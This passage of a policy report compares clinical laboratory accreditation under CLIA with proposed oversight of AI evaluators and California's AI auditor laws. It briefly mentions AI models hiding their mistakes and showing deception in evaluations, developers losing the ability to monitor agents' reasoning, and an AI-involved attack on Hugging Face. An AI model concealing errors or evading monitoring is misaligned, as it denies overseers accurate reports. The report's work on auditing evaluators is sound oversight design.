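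A similar case occurred at Reference Pathology Services, also in Maryland, where staff reused filters from cervical cancer test kits in about 6,000 cases and the laboratory failed to run required controls. Westgard reports that CAP accredited the laboratory in January 2003 while violations were occurring. Again, inspectors acted after an employee alerted the authorities.

### What the inspectors could have seen

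Pennell Painter, a laboratory director whom Paxton interviewed, said a typical inspection could not reasonably be expected to uncover such problems. Kent Lewandrowski, a pathologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, added that the regulations were not designed to detect fraud. An edited control log does make a laboratory look well run to an inspector, but the editing left other evidence that an inspector could have looked for.

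| Evidence | How an inspector might have found it |
|---|---|
| Edited control values | Compare the log with the instrument's own readings |
| Ignored confirmatory tests | Follow several positive HIV results through to confirmation |
| Repeated service calls and breakdowns | Ask the distributor for its service records |
| The state's findings of November 2002 | Ask the state for its latest report |
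| Employees' concerns | Interview technologists without their supervisors |

The choice of specimens to trace also matters. If a laboratory has issued 100,000 results, of which 460 are questionable, an inspector who traces 20 at random has about a 9 per cent chance of picking at least one questionable result. If the controls failed in a fifth of one instrument's runs, an inspector who checks ten runs on each instrument has about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one of that instrument's failed runs. This works only if the inspector looks at the original readings, because every edited run would appear to have passed.

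The case raises doubts about peer inspection. The state's surveyors found serious faults in the laboratory's management, and five months later CAP's inspectors found only minor ones in the same areas. The laboratory may have improved somewhat in between, but CMS later found that the hospital had not monitored whether the laboratory carried out its plan to correct the faults. If CAP had known about the state's findings, its inspectors would have had good reason to look harder. But the state's surveyors also missed the falsified controls, so replacing peers with government employees would not have been enough to catch them.

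### Complaint lines and notice of inspections

CAP had employed someone to handle complaints since 1992, but some staff at Maryland General did not know they could complain to CAP. From October 2004, all 6,000 CAP-accredited laboratories had to display a sign with a free telephone number and a promise of confidentiality. CAP then received about 20 calls a month, or roughly one a year for every 25 laboratories. Perhaps a tenth of the calls suggested serious problems. Two potentially serious cases a month is enough to make the sign and telephone line useful, though the figures do not show how many employees were still afraid to call.

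Cummings's bill, which Congress did not pass, would have gone further. It would have banned retaliation against employees who reported problems and allowed them to sue over it. It would also have made the agencies share their findings and required unannounced inspections, with a fine of up to $2,000 for anyone who tipped off a laboratory. CMS separately told the hearing that it was preparing stricter rules on communication between inspectors.

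Routine inspections are announced today, and CAP may give two weeks' notice. With notice, a laboratory can have an instrument serviced or leave it switched off for the day. At Maryland General, an inspector on a surprise visit might have watched a control fail and seen what the technologist did next, though the visit would not have undone months of edited records. An accreditor could still give some notice of planned visits, which need specialists and documents, and add short surprise visits to watch ordinary work.

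### What an inspector could check at an AI evaluator

Inspectors can find similar faults in an AI evaluator's records without needing a model with a known behaviour. They could start on the following today.

| Practice | What the inspector asks for | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Run logs | Every run behind one figure in a report | Missing runs, with no written rule for excluding them |
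| Fixed versions | The model version, instructions and tools used in each run | A change partway through the job |
| Staff competence | Training records and scores on transcripts with known labels | Readers who started work before anyone had checked their scoring |
| Containment | The safety check made before the run, and a demonstration of the barriers | The person who built the environment also approved it |
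| Conflicts of interest | Contracts, sources of income, and staff's shareholdings | One developer provides most of the income |
| Negative and unwelcome findings | A list of every job and experiment the evaluator began | Work that ended without a report |

An inspector could trace a number in a report as CAP's inspectors trace a specimen. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model hid its mistake in 12 of 2,000 runs, or 0.6 per cent. The inspector finds in the log that the evaluator started 2,300 runs and discarded 300 as technical failures. If the model hid its mistake in 30 of the discarded runs, the rate across all runs is 42 in 2,300, or 1.8 per cent. The evaluator may have had a good reason to discard them, but it should have written its rule for discarding runs before it saw the results and reported how many runs the rule removed.

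The closest equivalent of an edited control occurs when an AI judge fails its check on labelled transcripts and someone changes the labels or drops the difficult items until it passes. A log that records every change and keeps the old value visible would make this much harder to hide. The inspector should also check the evaluator's log against someone else's record. If the evaluator reached the model through the developer's servers, the developer will usually have its own count of the requests. A large difference needs an explanation, as a distributor's list of service calls would have in Baltimore.

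Checking the model version is harder with black-box access, because the evaluator has to rely on the developer's label. The evaluator can run the same prompts at the start and end of the job and look for changes larger than chance would produce. This will not detect every substitution, so the developer should also sign a statement that it kept the version fixed.

Unwelcome findings need special attention because an evaluator can leave them out without falsifying anything. It might try five kinds of scenario, find deception in one, and report only the other four because the contract required only those. It might also search for a dangerous behaviour in ten ways and report only the one that produced a dramatic example. If evaluators registered each experiment before running it, an inspector could compare the register with the report in an afternoon. Evaluators could still do exploratory work,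 provided they labelled it as such.

Confidentiality could prevent much of this inspection. A CAP inspector reads patients' records under established rules, but an evaluator's transcripts may contain a developer's unreleased technology. Contracts between developers and evaluators would therefore have to allow inspection from the start. If a developer refuses, the accreditor should exclude that job from the accreditation, and the evaluator should not mention its accreditation in its report on that job.

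### Finding disinterested inspectors

CAP can usually send inspectors who have no connection with the laboratory they inspect, because it can choose them from thousands of other laboratories. An accreditor of AI evaluators would have only a few hundred people to choose from.

The evaluators would have enough staff to inspect one another. If each of the eight founders of the AI Evaluator Forum were inspected every two years, and each inspection took four people five days, the work would take 80 person-days a year, or about a third of one employee's time. Finding independent inspectors would be much harder. Each organisation could draw inspectors from the seven others, but some of those would compete with it for contracts, rely on the same funders or employ former colleagues of its staff. If an organisation specialises in testing for deception, the few people who understand its methods best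 may all be rivals or friends.

Government institutes could lend staff, but they also test the major developers' models and depend partly on the developers' cooperation, so they may be reluctant to criticise an evaluator the developers like. The institutes would need inspectors too.

A mixed team would probably work better than one of peers alone. The accreditor could employ a permanent team leader who inspects every evaluator and can compare them. A working evaluator would supply technical knowledge, and someone from computer security or laboratory accreditation would examine the logs and containment. The working evaluator should declare any connections to the organisation being inspected and have no vote on the outcome. The accreditor should also forbid organisations from inspecting each other, and publish which organisations supplied each team.

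Exchanging practices has a drawback in such a small field, because evaluators that copy one another's judge models and search methods will also miss the same problems. Inspectors should freely pass on good record-keeping practices but be slower to recommend a single method of finding deception.

### Employees who talk to outside evaluators

At Maryland General, employees knew about the failed controls long before any inspector did. Employees of AI developers may also know that an evaluator received the wrong version of a model or never saw an important result. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 is about what happens when such employees work closely with outsiders.

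Around the start of that month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report citing people familiar with the matter, who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, says the three called the company's reasons a pretext and alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

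Balesni and Korbak both link their dismissals to contact with outside groups. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

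OpenAI denies this. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and remained committed to working with them.

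Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to decide who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, but an employee assigned to help an evaluator must be able to answer its questions. The dispute is a good reason to write down in advance what employees may tell an evaluator. The contract could list the subjects they may discuss freely and name a person who must rule quickly on anything else. If an employer claims that an employee disclosed too much, an independent body could examine the confidential evidence and give both sides written reasons for its decision.

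An accreditor also needs its own complaint line, open to staff at both the evaluator and the developer. CAP can promise confidentiality to a technologist in a large hospital, but that promise is harder to keep at an evaluator with 15 or 20 employees, where a detailed complaint may reveal who wrote it. Inspectors could make complainants less conspicuous by interviewing every employee in private at each visit and asking them all the same questions about discarded runs, pressure from clients and findings left out of reports.

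## Who may accredit, and who checks the accreditors

CMS had approved CAP, the accreditor whose inspectors missed the falsified controls at Maryland General. A laboratory accredited by an approved accreditor has deemed status, so the government does not routinely inspect it. CMS checks accreditors by reviewing their rules before approving them and by sending a second team to some of the laboratories they have inspected. In 2006 Congress's auditors found serious weaknesses in both checks. California has since passed laws on who may audit AI systems, but those laws contain much less about checking the auditors' work.

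### How CMS approves an accreditor

A private body that wants to accredit laboratories under CLIA must show CMS how its requirements compare with the federal ones. Its requirements may be worded differently or go further, but as a whole they must be at least as strict. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006), an accreditor must seek reapproval at least every six years and submit any change to its requirements 30 days before it takes effect.

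Seven accreditors had CMS approval in fiscal year 2021. The numbers of laboratories come from CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025).

| Accreditor | Laboratories, FY 2021 | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| College of American Pathologists (CAP) | 6,677 | Hospital laboratories |
| COLA | 5,930 | Physicians' offices |
| The Joint Commission | 2,119 | Hospital laboratories |
| AABB | 226 | Blood banks |
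| American Society for Histocompatibility and Immunogenetics | 120 | Tissue typing |
| Accreditation Commission for Health Care | 116 | Several kinds of health-care facility |
| American Association for Laboratory Accreditation | 4 | Testing laboratories of many kinds |

State agencies working for CMS inspected about 18,000 other laboratories. A laboratory can choose a state inspector or a private accreditor. Among the private accreditors, CAP sends inspectors who work in other laboratories, while COLA sends its own surveyors. The Joint Commission also accredits hospitals, so a hospital can use one organisation for its wards and its laboratory.

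Letting laboratories choose their accreditor can raise standards. A tissue-typing laboratory can pick inspectors who know tissue typing, and an accreditor can attract customers with a reputation for rigour. But a laboratory that dislikes a strict inspection can also switch accreditors and take its fees with it. CMS's approval sets a minimum for accreditors' written requirements, but does much less to control how thoroughly they inspect.

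GAO found several such differences. Private accreditors gave more notice of inspections than CMS allowed state agencies to give. Joint Commission surveyors concentrated on the previous 12 months of testing, while state surveyors had to review all 24 months since the last inspection. CAP encouraged its volunteer inspectors to take a training course, which it now requires. The Joint Commission put new requirements into effect in January 2004, six months before CMS approved them. When CMS examined them closely a year later, it found them weaker than CLIA's in several critical areas.

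None of this proves that competition caused the leniency. Until 2005, CMS reviewed only the written requirements, so an accreditor could have become lax even without competitors.

### The disparity rate

CMS checks an accreditor's inspections through validation surveys. A state agency inspects an accredited laboratory within 90 days of the accreditor's visit, and CMS compares the two sets of findings, looking only at serious (condition-level) deficiencies. If the state finds one that the accreditor did not report but that was probably present during the accreditor's visit, CMS counts the laboratory as a disparity.

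disparity rate = laboratories where the accreditor missed a serious deficiency ÷ all laboratories surveyed

If the rate over a year is 20 per cent or more, CMS must review whether the accreditor still deserves approval. It can also start a review at a lower rate if the surveys show widespread or systematic problems.

The table compares three invented accreditors.

| | Accreditor A | Accreditor B | Accreditor C |
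|---|---|---|---|
| Validation surveys | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Laboratories with serious deficiencies | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Of these, missed by the accreditor | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Disparity rate | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of deficient laboratories missed | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Automatic review | No | No | Yes |

Accreditor A missed three-quarters of its deficient laboratories but stays below the threshold for CMS review. Accreditor B missed all of its deficient laboratories but has the best rate of the three. Accreditor C caught the largest share, yet it is the only one that CMS must review.

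The disparity rate is the share of laboratories with serious deficiencies multiplied by the share of those that the accreditor misses. If fewer than 20 per cent of an accreditor's laboratories have serious deficiencies, its rate stays below the 20 per cent trigger even if its inspectors miss all of them. The rate is therefore a poor measure of the inspectors' skill, although it is a reasonable estimate of how many accredited laboratories have an undetected problem, which matters to patients.

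CMS could also publish the share missed, but that figure would often be based on very few laboratories. If 9 of 12 were missed, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent.

The rate also depends on the state's surveyors, because if they miss the same fault as the accreditor, CMS records agreement. This could easily have happened at Maryland General.

### What GAO found in 2006

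Between 1999 and 2003, state surveyors carried out 1,371 validation surveys of accredited laboratories. In 64 of these surveys (4.7 per cent), they found serious deficiencies that the accreditor had missed. GAO did not report how many deficient laboratories the accreditors caught, so the share they missed is unknown.

GAO's main criticism was that many validation surveys took place at the same time as the inspections they were meant to check. The two teams could discuss their findings, and inspectors may work more carefully when someone is watching. The best evidence comes from a parallel programme in which federal surveyors checked the work of state agencies.

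| Federal checks of state inspections, 1999–2003 | Number | Found a missed serious deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the state's inspection | 826 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Separately | 274 | 13 (4.7%) |

Separate checks were about 39 times as likely to find something. Differences between the laboratories may explain some of this gap, but the gap is too large to dismiss. It also resembles the gap between open and blind proficiency testing.

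The evidence on private accreditors is weaker than GAO made it seem. GAO stressed that 58 of the 64 surveys that found missed deficiencies were separate rather than simultaneous. But most validation surveys of accredited laboratories were probably separate. CMS had no overall count. COLA and CAP each said that about a tenth of their own were simultaneous, and the Joint Commission said a third, all for somewhat different years. If 15 per cent of all these surveys were simultaneous, then simultaneous surveys found a missed deficiency about 3 per cent of the time and separate surveys about 5 per cent.

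CMS was also late in reviewing the accreditors' rules, and the accreditors kept operating while their reviews were overdue. Reviews of CAP, COLA, the Joint Commission and Washington state's licensing programme due between 1997 and 2001 finished about 40 months late on average. At the end of 2005, COLA's next review was about three years overdue.

CMS blamed a shortage of staff. The CLIA programme had about 21 full-time positions, down from a peak of 29, yet it had a surplus of about $70 million from laboratories' fees. It could not spend the surplus on new staff because it belonged to a larger division with a staffing limit, and the division had not asked for an exception. A law that funds an accreditation scheme from fees should therefore also let the scheme use them to hire staff.

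GAO could not tell whether laboratories were getting better or worse. Each accreditor had its own definition of a serious deficiency, and CMS did not routinely collect the accreditors' findings. Inspectors also held back some findings because they saw their role as educational. CMS had told state surveyors that, for two years, they should not cite laboratories for breaking certain new quality-control rules, and it later extended that period to about four years.

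### CMS's reply and the accreditors' objections

CMS agreed with GAO's general conclusion and accepted 11 of its 13 recommendations. It rejected a call for proficiency testing every quarter instead of three times a year. It also said it already met the recommendation to make almost all validation surveys of accredited laboratories separate. The accreditors' estimates roughly support that claim for CAP and COLA, but not for the Joint Commission.

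CMS argued that laboratories had improved because the share with any deficiency had fallen from about 80 per cent in 1994 to 42 per cent in 2004. GAO replied that these figures mixed serious deficiencies with minor ones, began when physicians' offices were new to regulation, and left out accredited laboratories. Because of that last omission, the figures can't show whether accreditors do their job.

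COLA's chief executive, Douglas Beigel, told Congress that serious deficiencies had declined in laboratories that COLA had inspected repeatedly, according to CLP's *COLA Says GAO Report Fails to Recognize Improvements in Laboratory Quality* (2006). The laboratories may have improved, but COLA's own inspectors counted the deficiencies, and the same decline would have appeared if they had become more lenient. Only an outside check can distinguish between the two explanations.

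### The latest published rates

CMS published its latest available results in September 2025. They cover fiscal year 2021, when CMS had paused validation surveys because of the pandemic, so very few took place.

| Accreditor | Validation surveys | Laboratories with serious deficiencies | Published disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 11, of which CMS excluded 1 | 0 of the remaining 10 | Not applicable |
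| COLA | 16 | 1, which COLA had also found | 0% |
| The Joint Commission | 2 | 0 | Not applicable |
| The other four | 0 | – | Not applicable |

COLA's perfect rate is based on a single deficient laboratory. CAP's ten clean surveys are also weak evidence, because if a fifth of CAP's laboratories had serious deficiencies, ten surveys would still find none about 11 per cent of the time. The survey that CMS excluded had found serious deficiencies, and CMS says only that it removed the survey "for administrative purposes".

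In a normal year, CMS aims to validate about 5 per cent of accreditors' inspections. With 15,192 accredited laboratories, half of them due for inspection each year, that would be about 380 surveys instead of 29. CMS plans to cover 2022 to 2024 in its next report, but until then the public has almost no recent evidence of how much the accreditors miss.

For hospitals and some other facilities, CMS has been trying a different method, in which an observer watches and scores the accreditor's team and nobody inspects the facility a second time. CMS began designing the method in 2018, paused the pilot in 2019 and resumed it in fiscal year 2024. Watching inspectors can reveal poor technique that a list of deficiencies would not. But it only shows how they work while observed, and GAO's comparison of simultaneous and separate checks is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

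### California's register of AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher status. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must avoid financial and other ties that could impair their independence, and may not seek a job with a client during an audit. They may not retaliate against employees who report misconduct. A state agency can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

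A law-firm article on Mondaq says that auditors who register must list their certifications, describe their services and supply an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and may not audit their own earlier work. These duties would give an inspector plenty to examine, as CLIA's record-keeping rules do.

The definition of a covered audit may exclude much of the work this scheme would need to reach. A covered audit is an audit of the controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a company followed the safety framework that California requires it to publish would probably count. A search for deception that a developer commissions for its own purposes might not count unless state law required it.

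Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules because their own board already regulates them. That makes sense for conflicts of interest, but an accountant's licence is no evidence that its holder can recognise a deceptive model.

### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 lets the agency designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

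Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that met the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This gives developers a modest reason to commission an audit.

An early draft went much further than the final law and would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Many more developers would have wanted certificates, but they would also have had a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Laboratories have a similar choice of accreditor, but CMS at least sends a second team to inspect some laboratories. The final law is safer than the draft in this respect.

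A later draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards, and IVOs would have judged whether a model met the advanced ones. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the two levels of standards.

### Deadlines and further proposals

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some deadlines forward. According to Mondaq, the agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028. The article gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for the register. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

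The order also asked a group of experts whether the state should go further, for example by placing IVOs inside AI companies. The recommendations in the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, include state baseline standards and compulsory independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models. The governor's office announced the recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals, and existing laws still let developers decide whether to hire an IVO.

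Other states may follow. California's 2025 frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues. They also say California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating AI.

The federal approach is voluntary, and no court can enforce the White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord calls for internal controls and an external auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

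### How the arrangements compare

| | Who sets the standard | Who pays | Who checks the work again | Accuracy on known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIA | CMS; accreditors can be stricter | Laboratories, through fees | State agencies, on a sample of accredited laboratories | Required for regulated analytes |
| AB 1405 | The legislature, with auditors' own written procedures | Auditors pay to register | The agency may investigate alleged violations | Absent from the legislature's summary |
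| SB 813 | The agency, after consulting developers, auditors and others | The company under assessment may pay the IVO | No routine check | Not required |
| November 2026 proposals | The state | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

The last column is the most important. An applicant could satisfy every criterion listed in SB 813 without ever having found a hidden behaviour in a model. It could have excellent staff, careful conflict-of-interest rules and well-documented methods that don't work. Laboratories must pass tests on samples with known answers, whoever accredits them, because a laboratory with good paperwork can still produce wrong results.

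The agency could fix this without a new law, because the criteria in SB 813 are a minimum and applicants must demonstrate competence. By May 2027 the agency could require each applicant to examine several models, some with planted behaviours and some without, and to report what it found. Little is known about what pass mark would be reasonable, so at first it would be better to publish the scores than to use them to exclude applicants.

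SB 813 is also weak on repeat checks. An IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on changes to its funding and governance, but nobody has to repeat any of its audits. Validation surveys are the closest thing laboratories have to the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues recommended, while California has so far legislated only for the first layer of auditors.

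### Who pays the evaluator

SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report but doesn't remove the pressure to keep a client.

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 a year, whatever the findings. If a harsh report would cut the chance of another contract from 90 to 50 per cent, it would cost the evaluator $200,000 in expected income the following year. That would be a significant loss for a small evaluator with two or three clients.

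Developers also provide more than money. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. METR still published findings embarrassing to OpenAI, so there is no sign that the credits softened its report. But few evaluators could have paid for the credits themselves, and a developer can choose to withhold them. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so it may have been less able to detect some of the faults METR was looking for.

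Evaluators should disclose free access as they would income. SB 813 requires IVOs to have no operational dependence on the companies they assess, and the agency will have to decide whether free access on this scale breaches that rule. If it does, someone other than those companies must pay for the computing.

One solution is to collect a fee from every large developer and let a neutral body choose the evaluator for each job. Developers would still pay for the evaluations but could not punish a critical evaluator by hiring another. The body would need to know what each evaluator is good at, which is another reason to score evaluators on known cases. It would also have to settle disputes over confidential material, since a developer could no longer pick an evaluator it trusts.

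Running the register will cost money too. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If 100 auditors registered and split the full cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for a large accounting firm but a significant one for an evaluator with 15 employees. A fee that rises with income would keep small specialists on the register.

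### Checking an accreditor in a small field

A disparity rate would work badly for AI evaluators. With 20 accredited evaluators, validating 5 per cent of inspections would mean at most one survey per cycle. Even if a second team visited all 20, it might find serious faults in only three or four, so a single miss by the accreditor would greatly change its rate.

The accreditor's inspectors could instead take a test of their own. Someone could assemble 40 sets of evaluators' records and insert a serious fault into half of them, such as discarded runs that the report never mentions or a judge model that changed halfway through a job. If the inspectors found 15 of the 20 faults and wrongly reported faults in two of the 20 clean sets, their miss rate would be 25 per cent and their false-alarm rate 10 per cent. Neither figure would depend on how many real evaluators were deficient. The inspectors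 would know it was a test, so a regulator should also send a separate team to repeat some real inspections without seeing the first team's report.

The regulator should publish these results within months. Most laboratories are still doing similar tests when CMS reports on inspections from four years earlier, but an AI evaluator's methods could have changed completely in that time.

There may be room for only one accreditor at first. Evaluators could not then shop for a lenient one, but they would have no alternative if it insisted on a poor method, so they would need a right of appeal to the regulator. If competitors appear later, the regulator should impose one definition of a serious deficiency on all of them. CLIA had no such common definition when GAO tried to compare its accreditors. An evaluator that changes accreditor should have to give its last inspection report to the new one.

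## Whether accreditation and proficiency testing improve accuracy

By 2006 CMS had been enforcing the 1992 laboratory regulations for more than a decade, yet GAO still could not tell whether laboratories were getting better. Proficiency test scores, the accuracy of patients' results and patients' health each need separate evidence, because an improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in the next. Scores have mostly risen. Patients' results have probably become more accurate too, though better instruments may account for much of that improvement. There is little evidence about patients' health beyond a computer simulation from 1992.

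### Scores over time

Some of the largest improvements were among customers of the American Proficiency Institute, which sells proficiency tests to physicians' offices, clinics and small hospitals. *Proficiency Testing Accuracy in the United States* (Edson, 2005) compared failure rates among the institute's customers in 1994, when CLIA first required them to take part, with those in 2004. GAO analysed CMS's data for laboratories that CAP and the Joint Commission inspected, most of them in hospitals.

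*Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services* reports improvements at specialised hospitals in north-west Ethiopia, and *Implementation of GeneXpert MTB/Rif proficiency testing program* reports improvements at Ugandan sites that use an automated test for tuberculosis.

| Laboratories | Test | Failures in first year | Failures in last year |
|---|---|---|---|
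| American Proficiency Institute customers, 1994 and 2004 | Cholesterol | Nearly 19% | 3.2% |
| The same | Positive urine cultures | 35% | 7.3% |
| The same | Positive gonorrhoea cultures | Over 23% | 6% |
| Inspected by CAP, 1999 and 2003 | Regulated tests | 4.1% | 6.8% |
| Inspected by the Joint Commission, 1999 and 2003 | Regulated tests | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Ethiopian hospitals, 2020 and 2022 | All tests with recorded results | 40.3% | 20.6% |
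| Ugandan sites, 2016 and 2018 | Tuberculosis | 12.5% | 3.7% |

The studies define failure differently, so the percentages can be compared only within a row. GAO, for example, counted only the repeated failures that make a laboratory's performance "unsuccessful" under the federal rules.

Edson was the institute's president and had an interest in showing that its customers improved, but other American data show a similar trend. According to Peterson and colleagues, an unpublished CDC review of the scores that providers reported to CMS from 1994 to 2005 found improvement for most tests.

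The rise in failures at hospital laboratories is the main exception. Laboratories that added tests would have had more chances to fail, which may explain some of the rise. But these laboratories were inspected regularly throughout, so the figures do not support the idea that oversight raises scores year after year.

### Practice, withdrawal and better instruments

Laboratories may score better because they get used to the test. In the Ethiopian study, the odds of failure were 7.5 times higher when a laboratory reported a result without the proper unit of measurement. A laboratory that learns to fill in the form correctly will get a better score even if its measurements are no more accurate. Peterson and colleagues describe an analysis of CAP's programmes in which scores improved fastest in a laboratory's first three or four years, as one would expect if staff were learning how the test works.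 Scores then kept improving more slowly, which suggests that something besides practice also raised them.

In Uganda, 17 of the 32 unsatisfactory scores came from laboratories taking part for the first time. This also looks like a practice effect, but 22 of the 32 failures involved wrong test results rather than other errors or missing answers, so some of the newcomers probably had real problems to fix.

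Average scores also rise when weak laboratories leave. New York State introduced proficiency testing for two reproductive hormones, LH and FSH, and sent out a second round four months after the first. Rej reports that the average score for LH rose from 80.1 to 91.4 per cent, and that the number of failing laboratories fell from 19 to 6 for LH and from 10 to 1 for FSH. New instruments are unlikely to have spread through the state so quickly. Rej attributes the change partly to real improvement and partly to laboratories that stopped offering the tests. Patients benefit when a bad laboratory stops testing, provided they can still get the test elsewhere, but the remaining laboratories have not necessarily improved.

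The national figures are also harder to interpret because some laboratories left proficiency testing. Failure rates fell at the physicians' offices that state agencies and COLA inspected, but many offices had switched to waived tests, which do not require proficiency testing. The offices that switched may have been the ones that did worst on the tests. GAO reports that the share of all laboratories subject to inspection and proficiency testing fell from about 30 per cent in 1998 to 19 per cent in 2005.

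Technology is the hardest influence to separate from oversight, because instruments and reagents improved during the same years and laboratories would have bought many of them without any federal law. In *The Validity of Proficiency Testing*, Lawson, Tholen and colleagues (1995) tried to separate the effect of time from that of experience in one of CAP's programmes. In routine chemistry, results improved significantly over time. In the groups followed from 1987 to 1993 and from 1989 to 1993, laboratories with more previous experience of proficiency testing did not do significantly better than those with less. In a larger group, followed from 1991 to 1993, they did, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). One would expect these results if better instruments helped all laboratories and practice added a little.

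### The missing comparison group

A good test of CLIA would have compared laboratories that had to follow it with similar laboratories that did not. Before the rules took effect, the CDC gathered the existing research on the five questions that Congress had asked HHS to study. *Literature review of research related to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments* (1992) reported over 800 articles whose titles looked relevant, but most were evaluations of particular measuring methods, descriptions of programmes, anecdotes or opinions. The review summarised the conclusions of 90 articles without assessing whether their methods justified those conclusions, so it could not establish which requirements would reduce errors. It called for more research, but HHS had already published the main regulations.

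Once the law covered nearly all laboratories, researchers could still compare those used to regulation with those new to it. *Variation in Proficiency Testing Performance by Testing Site* (Stull, Hearn and colleagues, *JAMA*, 1998) made this comparison. According to Peterson and colleagues, hospital and independent laboratories had satisfactory scores 97 per cent of the time, and all other sites, including physicians' offices, 91 per cent. The newly regulated sites therefore had three times the rate of unsatisfactory scores. Long experience of regulation may have helped the hospitals, but they also tended to have trained laboratory staff and larger workloads, and the comparison cannot show which of these mattered.

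### Accuracy of patients' results

In 2008 Peterson and colleagues concluded that no single study had unequivocally shown that proficiency testing reduces errors in patients' results. They still thought it probably did reduce them, and the best support for this view comes from laboratories' investigations of their failures.

In one CAP study, laboratory directors reviewed the causes of repeated unacceptable results. Half of the investigations found and corrected a problem with an instrument, a method or another technical part of testing. The directors blamed only 4.4 per cent of the failures on the format or materials of the proficiency test. Repairing a badly calibrated instrument also improves patients' results. However, the directors were judging their own laboratories and may have settled on a plausible cause because they had to give one.

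Peterson and colleagues also describe a 1994 study by the Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene, which found that laboratories tended to do better after an unsatisfactory score revealed a problem they could fix. This is a good reason to follow up each failure. But passing a later test on the same kind of sample is weaker evidence of accuracy than a check on patients' specimens.

New York checked patients' specimens by remeasuring cholesterol in samples that laboratories had already reported, and found that 88 per cent of the laboratories' results were within 10 per cent of the reference value. The errors put 13 patients' specimens (4.4 per cent) in too low a risk category and 7 (2.4 per cent) in too high a one. The laboratories did about as well on proficiency tests, where roughly 85 per cent of results were within the same margin. These findings show that the tests measured something relevant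 to patients, but the state had no similar group of laboratories outside the programme, so it could not tell whether taking the tests had made laboratories more accurate.

### Accredited and non-accredited laboratories

Lawson and colleagues also compared CAP-accredited laboratories with others that took CAP's proficiency tests. The table gives the share of results that were unacceptable.

| Field | Year | Not accredited by CAP | Accredited by CAP |
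|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1991 | 2.62% | 1.36% |
| Chemistry | 1994 | 1.71% | 0.74% |
| Bacteriology | 1991 | 7.60% | 4.37% |
| Bacteriology | 1994 | 4.52% | 2.94% |

CAP-accredited laboratories had far fewer unacceptable results than laboratories without CAP accreditation, but both groups improved. In chemistry, the rate of unacceptable results fell by 0.91 percentage points in the laboratories without CAP accreditation and by 0.62 in the accredited ones. CAP accreditation therefore cannot explain most of the improvement over those years.

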